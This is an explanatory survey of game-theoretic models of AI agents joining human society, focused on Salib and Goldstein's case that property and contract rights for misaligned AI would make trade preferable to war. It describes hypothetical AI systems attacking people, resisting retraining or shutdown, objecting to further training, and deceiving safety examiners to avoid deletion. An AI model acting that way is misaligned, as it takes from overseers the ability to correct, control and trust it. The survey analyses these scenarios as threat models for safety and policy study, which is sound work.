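# Game-theoretic models of integrating new kinds of agents into human society

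## The games and population models used

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers now use it to study what happens when a new class of agents, above all AI agents, joins human society, including whether people and these agents will cooperate and whether that cooperation will last. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) count this among the fundamental political questions about how people can live together, and argue that models of purely human behaviour cannot answer it for mixed societies. Lo and Zhao (2026) distinguish two cases in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Behaviour that helps people may arise among AI systems and then fade, or it may persist but still not provide what people need to survive.

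Here, *newcomer agents* are any new class of agents joining an existing population, and a *hybrid population* is one in which people and newcomer agents interact in the same games. Newcomer agents are unusual players, first of all because somebody designs them. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) model each AI agent as following one fixed rule while the people around it keep learning. This is an idealisation. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) accept that an owner can in principle choose an agent's preferences far more freely than a human employee's, but add that developers who train a system cannot be sure what it has learned to pursue.

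Agents are also easy to copy, so a single agent with a large lead in reputation could monopolise a market, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). AI systems can also revise their behaviour much faster than people, who learn from experience and custom. Han and colleagues observe that existing models mostly treat artificial agents as independent of one another, although agents owned by one company may act together. A thousand such agents might then be better modelled as one player.

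### Payoff tables and equilibrium

A payoff table lists what a player receives for each combination of choices. In the tables below, the rows are the player's own choices and the columns are the other player's. Each game is symmetric, meaning that both players face the same table. One choice *dominates* another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

Most games have no dominant choice, and the standard tool for analysing them is the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, explain that if all players announced their equilibrium choices at the same moment, nobody would want to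 reconsider. They also describe an equilibrium as a self-enforcing agreement, which needs no court because each party wants to keep it as long as the others do. This is important when one of the parties is a machine that no court can punish.

Three games recur in this field. Each has two options, cooperate and defect, and in each both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, defecting pays more whatever the other does. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, use these numbers:

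| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | 4 | 2 |

Defecting earns 1 more in either column, so both players defect and get 2 each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. The mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran the first experiment of this kind at the Rand Corporation in January 1950, and Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, later added the story about two prisoners. Players in that experiment and the many that followed often cooperated to some extent. Holt and Roth conclude that the equilibrium can be a poor predictor of what people do but still a good guide to where cooperation will be hard to maintain. Software may have a way to sustain cooperation that people lack. Hadfield and Koh cite Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 result that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a single round if two programs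 can read each other's code, because each can make its choice depend on what the other's code will do.

In the *stag hunt*, each player's best choice is to do what the other does, whether that is cooperating or defecting. In the usual story, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
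| Defect | 3 | 2 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria in this game. A player gains nothing by defecting against a partner who will cooperate, so the only difficulty is knowing whether the partner will.

In the *snowdrift game*, also known as hawk-dove or chicken, each player's best reply is the opposite of what the other does. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather the other shovelled, but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck.

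| Snowdrift game | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

The snowdrift game has two equilibria in which one driver shovels and the other sits. If nothing determines which driver shovels, there is a third equilibrium in which each shovels with probability 1/2. A driver facing such a partner earns 2.5 on average whether they shovel or sit.

Much of the disagreement about newcomer agents is over which of these payoff tables describes the situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs to get cooperation. In a stag hunt, players may only need good reason to expect that others will cooperate. In a snowdrift game, some defection remains even at equilibrium.

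### Choosing between two equilibria

The stag hunt has two equilibria in which both players do the same thing, so predicting the outcome requires a way to choose between them. *Risk dominance* compares what a player loses by being the only one to leave each equilibrium. In the table above, a player who abandons mutual cooperation drops from 4 to 3, while one who abandons mutual defection drops from 2 to 0. The second loss is larger, so defection is risk-dominant, even though both players would be better off cooperating.

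R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, S for cooperating alone, T for defecting alone and P for mutual defection. Cooperation is risk-dominant if R − T > P − S. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) gives the equivalent condition R + S > T + P, which means that cooperating earns more on average against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Here cooperating would earn 2 and defecting 2.5. Raising the lone cooperator's payoff from 0 to 1 would make the two equal, and raising it further would make cooperating the better option. Compensating people whose trust was misplaced can therefore make cooperation risk-dominant without changing the reward for success.

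*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) gives the criterion a firmer basis than a rule of thumb for cautious players. In its model, options that currently do better become more common, and individuals occasionally switch at random. For large populations and games with two such equilibria, the long-run equilibrium is the risk-dominant one. In the stag hunt table, cooperation pays better only when more than two thirds of the population cooperate. Moving from universal defection to universal cooperation therefore requires over two thirds of the population to switch at random at about the same time, while moving back requires slightly more than one third. When random switches are rare, the larger coincidence is much less likely. The argument depends on random switches being about equally common in both states. If the rates differ, the other equilibrium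 can be the long-run one. That could well matter in a hybrid population, where programmed agents may err far less often than people do, or only in some circumstances.

### From players to populations

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) raises an objection to applying classical game theory to AI, because the theory implicitly assumes that every player has the same psychology of beliefs and desires. Evolutionary game theory assumes much less. Each individual has a behaviour, behaviours that earn more become more common, and individuals don't need to reason about each other. Behaviours can spread through biological reproduction or through imitation, in which people copy whoever seems to be doing well. Models of hybrid populations mostly use imitation.

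John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the central concept, the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, into wide use in 1973. It is a behaviour that, once common, cannot be displaced by a rare alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines it by two conditions. First, no alternative may earn more against the common behaviour than the common behaviour earns against itself. Second, if an alternative earns exactly as much, the common behaviour must earn more against that alternative than the alternative earns against itself.

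The first step is Nash's condition, and the second breaks ties. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose A, and 1 each in every other case. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still gets 1. But a few A-players in a population of B-players earn 1 against B-players, as B-players do, and 2 against each other, so A spreads. In the snowdrift game, the even mixture resists invasion. A pure defector earns 2.5 against the mixture, the same as everyone else. But against a defector, the mixture earns 1.5 and another defector earns only 1, so defectors fall behind as they become more common. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy.

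This concept measures resistance to small disturbances, and it contains no account of how the population moves. The *replicator equation* supplies one for very large populations. If x is the share of cooperators,

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (average payoff of cooperators − average payoff of defectors).

The replicator equation gives the direction and speed at which shares change. For the prisoner's dilemma above, the difference in payoffs is −1 at every x, so cooperation dies out from any mixed starting point. In the stag hunt the difference is 3x − 2, which is negative below two thirds and positive above, so the outcome depends on where the population starts. In the snowdrift game it is 1 − 2x, and the population settles at one half. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) write in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* that the equation is still the most widely used in the field after half a century.

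Real populations are finite, and people sometimes copy the wrong person. The *Fermi rule*, which takes its name from a formula in statistical physics, measures how likely one individual is to copy another. Someone compares their own payoff with that of a randomly chosen model and adopts the model's behaviour with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (payoff of model − own payoff))).

The *intensity of selection*, β, sets how strongly payoff differences affect whom people imitate. At β = 0, a person copies another with a probability of 50%, whatever their payoffs. If the other person's payoff is 1 unit higher, the probability is about 52% at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 1 and practically 100% at β = 10. People can also copy someone who is doing worse, with a probability of 27% at β = 1 if that person's payoff is 1 unit lower.

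Because chance affects which behaviours spread, a single newcomer can fail despite a better behaviour or succeed despite a worse one. The *fixation probability* is the chance that one individual's new behaviour spreads to the whole population. If the behaviour makes no difference to payoff, this chance is 1/N in a population of N. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, N = 20, β = 0.01, and each individual adds up its payoffs from all 19 others. Under the formula that Traulsen and colleagues derive, a lone cooperator among defectors has about a 0.4% chance of taking over, and a lone defector among cooperators has about a 19% chance. A neutral behaviour has a 5% chance.

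These two numbers also determine how much time the population spends in each state. If new behaviours appear rarely, each one either spreads to everyone or disappears before the next appears, so the population is nearly always uniform and only occasionally switches. Traulsen and Hauert show that it then spends more time in the state that is easier to enter and harder to leave. In the example, the ratio is about 54 to 1, so the population spends roughly 98% of its time in universal defection. Song and colleagues also use this share of time to measure success in hybrid populations, but in their model people may copy the AI agents, while the AI agents copy nobody.

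Values of β can't be compared directly between studies, because Traulsen and colleagues sum payoffs over all partners while Song and colleagues average them. In the example, β = 0.01 has about the same effect as β = 0.2 would have with averaged payoffs. Under the replicator equation, cooperators and defectors in the snowdrift game coexist forever, but in a finite population without new behaviours, chance eventually eliminates one of them. The average time this takes grows exponentially with population size, so in a large population the mixture is effectively permanent.

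### Designing the rules

The models so far take the payoff table as given. *Mechanism design* starts with a desired result and looks for rules, such as those of an auction or a voting system, under which self-interested choices produce it. A mechanism is *incentive-compatible* if participants do best by reporting their true preferences. Holt and Roth give the example of the clearinghouse that matches American medical graduates with hospitals. In the 1940s hospitals had competed by hiring students ever earlier, well over a year before graduation. Applicants now rank the posts they want, and under the algorithm Roth designed with Elliott Peranson, they do best by ranking honestly, even if they are unlikely to get their top choices. Gurney and Morstatter (2026) point out in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* that human institutions of this sort tend to presuppose participants who each persist as one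 person. Agents that can be copied need not meet that condition.

### Five senses of "stable"

Claims that integration would be "stable" can mean at least five things, and an arrangement may have some of these properties without the others.

The least demanding definition of stability is Nash's condition that no one gains by deviating alone. Universal defection in the prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, so an outcome that is stable in this sense is not necessarily good. Such an outcome may also break down when small groups change their behaviour together, as the game with options A and B showed.

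An arrangement can also meet a stronger condition, which is that rare alternatives cannot invade it. The stag hunt has two such arrangements, everyone cooperating and everyone defecting, because a few individuals who do the opposite cannot spread in either. Whether a hybrid population ends up cooperating would therefore depend on its history.

Over a long enough period, a population's history matters less. In the stag hunt above, if mistakes are rare and evenly spread, the population spends most of its time in defection, although cooperation also resists invasion. This forecast may be of little practical use if switching from one state to the other takes longer than the period we care about.

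These properties all assume fixed payoffs, but the payoffs will probably change if newcomer agents grow more capable. Suppose an authority fines every defector 2 units in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting now yields 2 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while cooperating yields 3 and 1, so cooperation becomes dominant. It passes every test above for as long as the authority can collect the fine, but the tests don't show whether it would survive a change in power. Similarly, in Lo and Zhao's model of competing AI systems, restricting which systems may operate can establish behaviour that benefits people, but this behaviour gradually erodes after the restrictions end unless people's own responses continue to reward it. The prospect of such a change can also create a *commitment problem*, in which two sides fail to make a deal they both want because one will later have reason to break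 it.

Finally, the side that gets less may or may not prefer the arrangement to leaving. In the snowdrift game, the driver who shovels gets 2 while the other gets 4, and the shoveller has no better option in the table given what the other driver is doing. But the table leaves out walking away. The shoveller would stay and accept the unequal split if walking away were worth 1, but would leave if it were worth 2.5. We can ask in the same way whether AI systems that could own property and make contracts would rather trade with people than fight them, and whether people would keep accepting a shrinking share of what they and the AI systems produce together.

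## A model in which AI systems may own property and make contracts

Under current law an AI system is property. Its owner may copy, retrain or delete it, and promises made to it are not legally binding. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that this status would push people and advanced AI systems towards war, and that a few commercial rights could make peace the better choice for both. They set aside whether AI systems are conscious or deserve rights, and ask only which rights would make people safer.

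The model covers AI systems that are *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue goals people don't fully share, and that can anticipate what people will do. The systems must also be moderately powerful. People can simply control weaker systems, and an overwhelmingly strong one would have nothing to fear from people and perhaps nothing to gain from them. The range in between is wide and may include systems that outperform people at most tasks. The model has two players, humanity and the AI systems, which may be copies with identical goals.

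### The default game

Each side chooses whether to attack the other or ignore it. An attack by people could mean shutting an AI system down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An attack by an AI system is anything that would stop people from pursuing their own goals. Either side would try to disable the other for good, because a half-beaten opponent could strike back. Both players face the same payoffs:

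| Default game | Other ignores | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 3,000 | 0 |
| Attack | 5,000 | 1,000 |

Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma and mutual attack is the only equilibrium. The payoffs rest on four assumptions. A successful attacker gains resources that the loser would have used. Attacks consume resources, cause damage and may fail. Attacking is better than being attacked and having to defend. Attacks by both sides destroy more than an attack by one, so the combined payoff falls from 6,000 under peace to 5,000 if one side attacks and 2,000 if both do.

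The conflict could start with an ordinary business decision. A system that shares 80% of a company's goals is worth more to the company than one that shares 40%, so the company will want to replace or retrain the poorer match. The system can't achieve its goals if that happens, so it has a reason to resist. If it does, the police and the government will side with the company. Salib and Goldstein point out that the company gets the benefit of a shutdown while everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

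Threatening to punish AI systems that do harm would not deter them in the default game. An AI system there owns nothing, so a fine would take nothing from it, and it already expects people to delete it or change its goals, so a court has nothing worse to threaten. Punishment would deter if people reliably spared the systems that behaved well, but they have no reason to, because they get 5,000 by attacking a peaceful system and 3,000 by leaving it alone.

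The right game depends on how much the two sides need each other. Salib and Goldstein accept that a stag hunt or a snowdrift game might fit instead, and choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. If AI systems run the power grid and people maintain the data centres, an attacker destroys much of what it wanted and its payoff is only 2,500. Leaving a peaceful opponent alone then has a higher payoff, so the game is a stag hunt before anyone has granted any rights.

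Dependence prevents conflict only if it is mutual. If people would get only 2,500 from attacking alone but the AI systems would still get 5,000, the AI systems do better by attacking whatever people do. People who foresee this will attack too, because they get 1,000 if both sides attack and nothing if only the AI systems do. Dependence may also be temporary. An AI system that needs its developer's staff and machines today may later learn to maintain itself, and the game would then become a prisoner's dilemma again.

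### A right not to be switched off

Some scholars who worry about AI suffering want to protect AI systems against the worst treatment, such as deletion or forced changes to their goals. Salib and Goldstein test whether such a right would also protect people. The owner could still make the system work full-time for human purposes. People therefore choose between exploiting AI systems and ignoring them, and the AI systems choose between obeying and attacking. The AI systems' payoff comes first in each cell:

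| Basic rights | People exploit | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems obey | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |
| AI systems attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |

AI systems that people exploit get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so they obey. People get 3,500 from exploiting obedient systems and 3,000 from leaving them alone, so they exploit them. This is the only equilibrium. It is peaceful, and both sides do better than in a war. But the peace lasts only as long as people keep exploiting the AI systems. If people left them alone, the systems could get 5,000 by attacking instead of 3,000 by obeying.

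Salib and Goldstein call this arrangement fragile, and simple algebra shows why. In the default game, people who attack a passive AI system get 5,000 and the system gets nothing. The right transfers an amount t from people to the system. The system obeys only if t is more than 1,000, its payoff from fighting back. People prefer exploiting the system to ignoring it only if 5,000 − t is more than 3,000, so t must be less than 2,000. A transfer of 1,500 meets both conditions. But if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, t would have to be both above 1,000 and below 999, so no right of this kind can keep the peace. This is true even though the game is still a prisoner's dilemma with its payoffs in the same order. Peace therefore depends on whether a one-sided attack is worth more than 4,000, and nobody could measure the real payoffs that precisely.

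AI systems would also find it hard to trust that the right will last, because everything it gives them comes from people, who always have a reason to take it back. An AI system that expects people to do so eventually is back in the default game and will want to attack first. If AI systems are growing stronger, people have a further reason to revoke the right early, while they still can.

### Contracts for ordinary goods

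Salib and Goldstein look for a right that makes both sides better off, and find one in the law of sale. Suppose that a buyer and a seller each get 3 if they trade and 1 if they don't. A buyer who takes the goods without paying, or a seller who takes the money without delivering, gets 5, and the other gets 0. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so strangers who recognize it won't trade.

An enforceable contract changes the payoffs. If one party breaks it, the other sues and wins damages, and after legal costs both end up with 2. When the other side keeps the bargain, a party now gets 3 for keeping it and 2 for breaking it. When the other side breaks it, the party gets 2 for keeping it and 1 for breaking it. Keeping the bargain is therefore the dominant choice, and the parties seldom need the court.

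No court could enforce a contract in which people and AI systems agree not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court, or no claimant. A court could enforce a small exchange, however. For example, people might sell an AI system computing time for its own purposes and receive a vaccine design in return.

The right to contract is of little use on its own. An AI system also needs the right to own property, or its owner could confiscate whatever it earned. And it needs the right to sue people who injure it or damage its equipment, or they could use threats to force it into any bargain they liked.

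Almost every legal system already lets corporations own property, make contracts and sue, though they are not human and pursue their own interests. Salib and Goldstein also use foreign companies to show that such rights can be secure without political ones. Foreign companies cannot vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because a government that did so would lose the benefits of their trade. Corporations show that courts can deal with a contracting party that isn't a person. They are weaker evidence that such a party will stay peaceful, because a corporation acts through people and could not survive without them.

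### Trade against attack

A single trade brings each side 3, while attacking a trusting partner brings 5,000. But trades can be repeated, so Salib and Goldstein combine trade and attack in a game with many rounds. In each round, the sides may trade, collect 3 each and go on to the next round. If either side attacks, the game ends and both receive the payoffs of the default game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than any attack can bring.

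| Contract game | Other trades | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | more than 5,000 | 0 |
| Attack | 5,000 | 1,000 |

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this game is a stag hunt, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. The rights make peace possible, but each side must also expect the other to choose it. A law that courts already enforce gives each side grounds for expecting the other to trade. This is part of their answer to a sceptic who thinks that law is irrelevant because two sides with so much to gain would find a way to trade anyway.

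They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Saumitra Jha (2013) found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading. In an experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo (2019), Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider's 1999 survey of research on trade between countries found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This evidence supports the general mechanism, but it comes from people and states with broadly similar needs, and the needs of AI systems and humans may differ a great deal.

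### How much trade peace requires

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade is worth so much more than war that the usual criteria for choosing between two equilibria favour it. One is *payoff dominance*, which selects the equilibrium that gives both players a higher payoff. Trade meets this criterion whenever it is an equilibrium.

Peace is risk-dominant only if V + 0 exceeds 5,000 + 1,000, where V is the value of all future trade. This requires more than 2,000 rounds. Between 1,667 and 2,000 rounds, peace is an equilibrium but attack is risk-dominant.

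The same payoffs determine how much trust each side needs. If the other side will trade with probability p, trading is worth pV on average, while attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), so trading is better when p is greater than 1,000/(V − 4,000).

| Rounds of trade ahead | Value to each side | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
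| 8,000 | 24,000 | 5% |

At 1,667 rounds, a player would have to be almost certain of the other's good faith to trade, but if the game will last long enough, even a suspicious player should. This supports Salib and Goldstein's conclusion, but only for a relationship that both sides expect to last well beyond the 1,667 rounds they give.

These sums count a later trade as worth the same as one today. Usually it is worth less, because the players are impatient or something may end the relationship first. If d is the value today of 1 unit in the next round, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − d). That is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994, and more than 6,000, as risk dominance requires, only if d is above 0.9995.

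In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would in general just increase the number of rounds needed. This is true only if the discount factor d is above 0.9994. At d = 0.9995, for instance, trade overtakes attack after 3,583 rounds instead of 1,667. Below 0.9994, trade never overtakes attack. At d = 0.999, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, less than an attack. In Filan's podcast interview, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib says that the model has no discount rate and that this would be false in the real world.

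How demanding the 0.9994 threshold is depends on how long a round lasts. Salib describes the players as choosing afresh every day, in which case they can discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still keep the peace. With monthly rounds, they can discount it by less than 1% a year. The payoffs of 3 and 5,000 are illustrative, so it may be more useful to state the condition without them. At a discount of 10% a year, endless trade is worth ten years' gains, so peace requires that the spoils of a one-sided attack be worth less than ten years of trade. Nobody has estimated the spoils or the gains from trade.

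### What the attacker keeps

Peace in the model also depends, more than it seems to, on the assumption that a player who attacks after years of trade ends up with 5,000 in total, not 5,000 on top of what it has already earned. Attacking after 1,000 rounds thus means giving up 3,000 in past earnings. After 1,667 rounds, attacking would leave the player poorer than before, so it would keep the peace even if it expected no further trade.

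Some past gains would be lost in a war. An AI system might lose computers it had bought, for example, but people who had received a cure for a disease would still know how to make it. If the attacker keeps everything it has earned, past trade no longer affects whether attacking is worthwhile, and future trade must always be worth more than 5,000 to keep the peace. The two sides would then need to have 1,667 rounds of trade ahead of them at every moment, however long they had already been trading, rather than being safe once they had completed that many.

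The attacker might also seize its victim's savings, in which case successful trade makes war more tempting. Suppose d is 0.9999, so future trade is always worth 30,000, and an attacker can take half of everything the other side has earned. The prize reaches 30,000 after about 16,667 rounds, or 46 years of daily trade. Both sides could predict that date, and each would want to attack before the other did. Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to make the prize smaller, such as a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AI systems took over. Losing those chips might hurt the AI systems far more than it would hurt people.

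The result of the three-round formal example in the article's appendix also depends on the question of past earnings. Each trade adds 4 to both sides' totals, so three trades give each side 12. Attacking a partner who doesn't attack gives the attacker 10 and the partner 0, and mutual attack gives each side 2. Salib and Goldstein call mutual trade the only risk-dominant equilibrium, but by their own numbers it ties with mutual attack. A player who abandons mutual trade to attack falls from 12 to 10, and one who abandons mutual attack to trade falls from 2 to 0, so either loses 2. Adding a fourth round would make trade risk-dominant by raising the 12 to 16.

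Letting attackers keep their earnings does more damage. A player who had earned 8 by the last round would finish with 18 by attacking and 12 by trading, so both players would attack. Since both would expect war in the last round, they would also attack in the second. The same reasoning would lead them to attack in the first, leaving each with 2 instead of 12.

A game with no known last round avoids this unravelling, and a footnote in the article states that cooperation depends on this condition. Yet the appendix describes a game of exactly three rounds in which peace is possible, but only because players who attack forfeit what they have earned.

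### Whether people will have anything to sell

Trade can continue indefinitely only if people have something that AI systems want to buy. People could sell land, energy or machines, but only until the AI systems owned them all. After that, people would have to sell their work. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to become better than people at every task they value, but argue that trade could still continue because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that each side gains by doing the work for which it gives up least.

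Suppose there are two kinds of work, research and repairs to data centres, with these outputs per hour:

| | Research | Repairs | Research given up per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system, per hour of computing | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person, per hour of work | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI system is better at both research and repairs, but it gives up 10 units of research for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only half a unit. Any price between those two figures benefits both. At 5 units of research per repair, a person who spends an hour making two repairs receives 10 units, instead of the 1 unit they would have produced by doing research. The AI system uses the 12 minutes of computing it saves to produce 20 units, pays the person 10 and keeps 10.

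If the AI system becomes ten times better at research but no better at repairs, it gives up 100 units of research for each repair it does itself, so it can pay people far more to do repairs. Progress in AI can therefore make human work more valuable. Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI system whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. There is always another prime to find, so the system does better by paying people to look after its servers than by using its own computing power for that.

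The example also shows that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that an AI system gains more by trading with people than by taking their resources. An hour of human work saves the AI system 12 minutes of computing, so it will never pay more than those 12 minutes can produce. If the energy and land that support a person for an hour could provide more than 12 minutes of computing, the AI system gains more by taking them. If it becomes ten times better at both kinds of work, an hour of human work saves it only a little over one minute.

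Salib and Goldstein recognise the problem and say that the outcome depends on which resource is scarce. An AI system that is short of chips has good reason to hire people, because they don't need chips to live. If it were short of energy, which people do need, it would have reason to seize the energy and let them die.

Filan raises the same difficulty about wages, which could be too low to live on. He adds that explaining a task to a person might take a very advanced system more effort than doing it. Salib agrees that both could happen, and that an oversupply of workers could push wages almost to zero. He says the argument requires only that neither side can foresee when worthwhile trade will end. If both expected a war on a known date, each would have a reason to start it now.

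Filan thinks such a date may be quite easy to foresee, because developers can improve software faster than people can improve themselves, and trade would help pay for the improvement. Salib says that one should be "medium worried" about this. His counterexample is the United States, which could overpower Guatemala and take its resources but buys its coffee instead, so a large difference in strength needn't lead to war. The example doesn't cover cases where the stronger side no longer wants what the weaker side sells.

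### Rights to withhold

Salib and Goldstein don't want AI systems to have every right that people have. They would withhold three that could upset the balance of the game:

- *Self-improvement.* An AI system that could quickly make itself more capable might change the payoffs before people could respond. People who expected this would be less likely to honour its other rights.
- *Replication.* Copying software is easy, so AI systems could soon outnumber people by a wide margin, and copies that acted together might no longer need to trade.
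- *Privacy.* AI systems could develop new abilities in secret. Wars are also likelier when the two sides disagree about who would win, and secrecy makes such disagreements harder to resolve.

The paper makes no firm recommendation about political rights. An AI system without a vote may fear that a later government will tax away its property. But political rights are partly a means of dividing public money, so granting them to AI systems would partly transfer resources away from people. A promise of political rights would therefore have the same credibility problem as a promise not to switch AI systems off.

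Once AI systems have property, punishment can deter them. A court can fine a system, bar it from certain kinds of business or, in an extreme case, shut it down. Salib and Goldstein would use these penalties to stop AI systems from making themselves more powerful without human oversight, or from buying weapons or political influence. AI systems might also have to report how they use their computing power, much as public companies must publish accounts. Penalties would depend on how much the offence helped the system escape control, because such an offence may do no harm at the time. Each of these duties makes peace worth less to the AI system, so their total burden must stay below what the system gains from trade.

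### When to grant the rights

Since the contract game is a stag hunt, an AI system's best choice depends on what it expects people to do. A promise of peace won't persuade it, because people who planned to attack would make the same promise. They would get 5,000 if the AI system believed them and 1,000 if it didn't.

Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting rights as soon as AI systems can benefit from using them, well before those systems become dangerous. At that stage people could still take everything the systems produce, so sharing the proceeds would be a *costly signal*, an action that only someone with sincere intentions would find worth taking. In the contract game, if trade is worth 9,000, the signal only has to persuade the AI systems that there is more than a 20% chance that people will trade.

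Salib and Goldstein also argue that early rights carry little risk, because people would unite to override them if AI systems did something terrible. But the easier the rights are to revoke, the less AI systems can infer from them about how people will behave when threatened. People also give up little by granting rights to a weak system if its work is worth little. Early rights would be a more informative signal if people kept honouring them after doing so required a larger sacrifice.

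### Reputation, profits and further training

Filan asks whether the model needs law at all, since most purchases are too small to justify a lawsuit and buyers rely instead on the seller's wish to keep a good reputation. Salib replies that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and that in a large economy it builds on law. Without property rights, an AI system could earn an excellent reputation and still lose all its money, because its owner would be legally entitled to take it.

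Developers' profits are a harder problem, because a company may not want to spend heavily on an AI system that is free to leave and work for itself. Salib suggests that the system could owe its maker perhaps 15% or 20% of its revenue until investors had earned a hundred times their money. He accepts that this levy would make peace slightly less attractive. If it took 20% of the AI system's gain from every trade, the number of rounds needed would rise from 1,667 to 2,084. Filan points out that a capped levy eventually ends, so it would not burden later trade, when the gains might be smallest.

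Developers would also lose the power to correct a system after its release, so Salib would place much of the liability for harm on the AI system itself. Developers could still be liable for careless training, which would give them a reason to instil better values before release.

The last difficulty Filan raises is that AI systems gain abilities gradually during training. A partly trained system may become capable enough to qualify for rights and then object to further training, which could change its goals. Its developer might have to stop there, even if the system could have become much more capable. Salib says he had not thought much about this problem. A developer that wanted to avoid it would have a reason to keep its systems just below the legal threshold for rights.

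If failing a safety test means deletion or retraining, an AI system has the same reason to deceive its examiners as it has to resist its owner in the default game. Salib thinks tests would fit the scheme better if the results determined which duties a system had to accept. For instance, a system that seemed likely to hoard raw materials might have to report how it used its metal.

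## Bargaining when one side keeps growing stronger

The payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's games stay the same from one round to the next. But AI systems may grow more capable, and a deal that suits both sides today may not suit the stronger side later. Political scientists use the *bargaining model of war* to study this problem between states. In the model, two sides can either agree on how to divide something or fight over it, with losses on both sides.

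### The bargaining range

War destroys things, so two sides who could foresee its result would do better to agree on that result without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two people dividing $100, each of whom can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each person between $31 and $69.

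Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the AI side would win a fight with probability p. Fighting costs the AI side cA and people cH, so on average the AI side gets p − cA from a fight and people get 1 − p − cH. Both sides prefer a peaceful split of the prize if the AI side's share is between p − cA and p + cH. This interval is the *bargaining range*. With p = 0.7 and costs of 0.1 each, it runs from 0.6 to 0.8.

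The width of the range is cA + cH, whatever p is. A difference in strength changes who gets more, but it doesn't explain why anyone fights. Indivisible prizes don't help much to explain it either. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that the two sides could draw lots with the same odds as the war and avoid its costs. But the loser might refuse to accept the draw.

Fearon concludes that rational opponents fight mainly because they have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or because they cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

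### A promise the stronger side would break

Suppose the two sides divide 1 unit in each of two periods and value both periods equally. The AI side would win a war today with probability p1 and a war next period with a higher probability, p2. A war today settles the division for both periods, and each side suffers its losses from fighting only once.

If people fight today, they get 2(1 − p1) − cH on average. If they keep the peace, they can at best have the whole unit today. In the second period the AI side can get p2 − cA by fighting, so it won't accept less. That leaves people at most 1 − p2 + cA in the second period and 2 − p2 + cA overall. They prefer to fight today if

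2(1 − p1) − cH > 2 − p2 + cA, or more simply, p2 − 2·p1 > cA + cH.

This is a two-period case of Powell's general condition, under which bargaining breaks down if one side's power grows by more in a single period than the amount that peace would save. With costs of 0.1 each, two starting points give different results:

| | AI side rises from 0.1 to 0.7 | AI side rises from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
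| p2 − 2·p1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Combined cost of war | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| People's payoff from war today | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Most that people can get from peace | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Result | War | Peace is possible |

In the first case, war leaves the AI side with 0.1. Both sides would be better off if the AI side could commit to taking 0.2 over the two periods and leaving people 1.8. It can't make that commitment, because in the second period it could get 0.6 by fighting.

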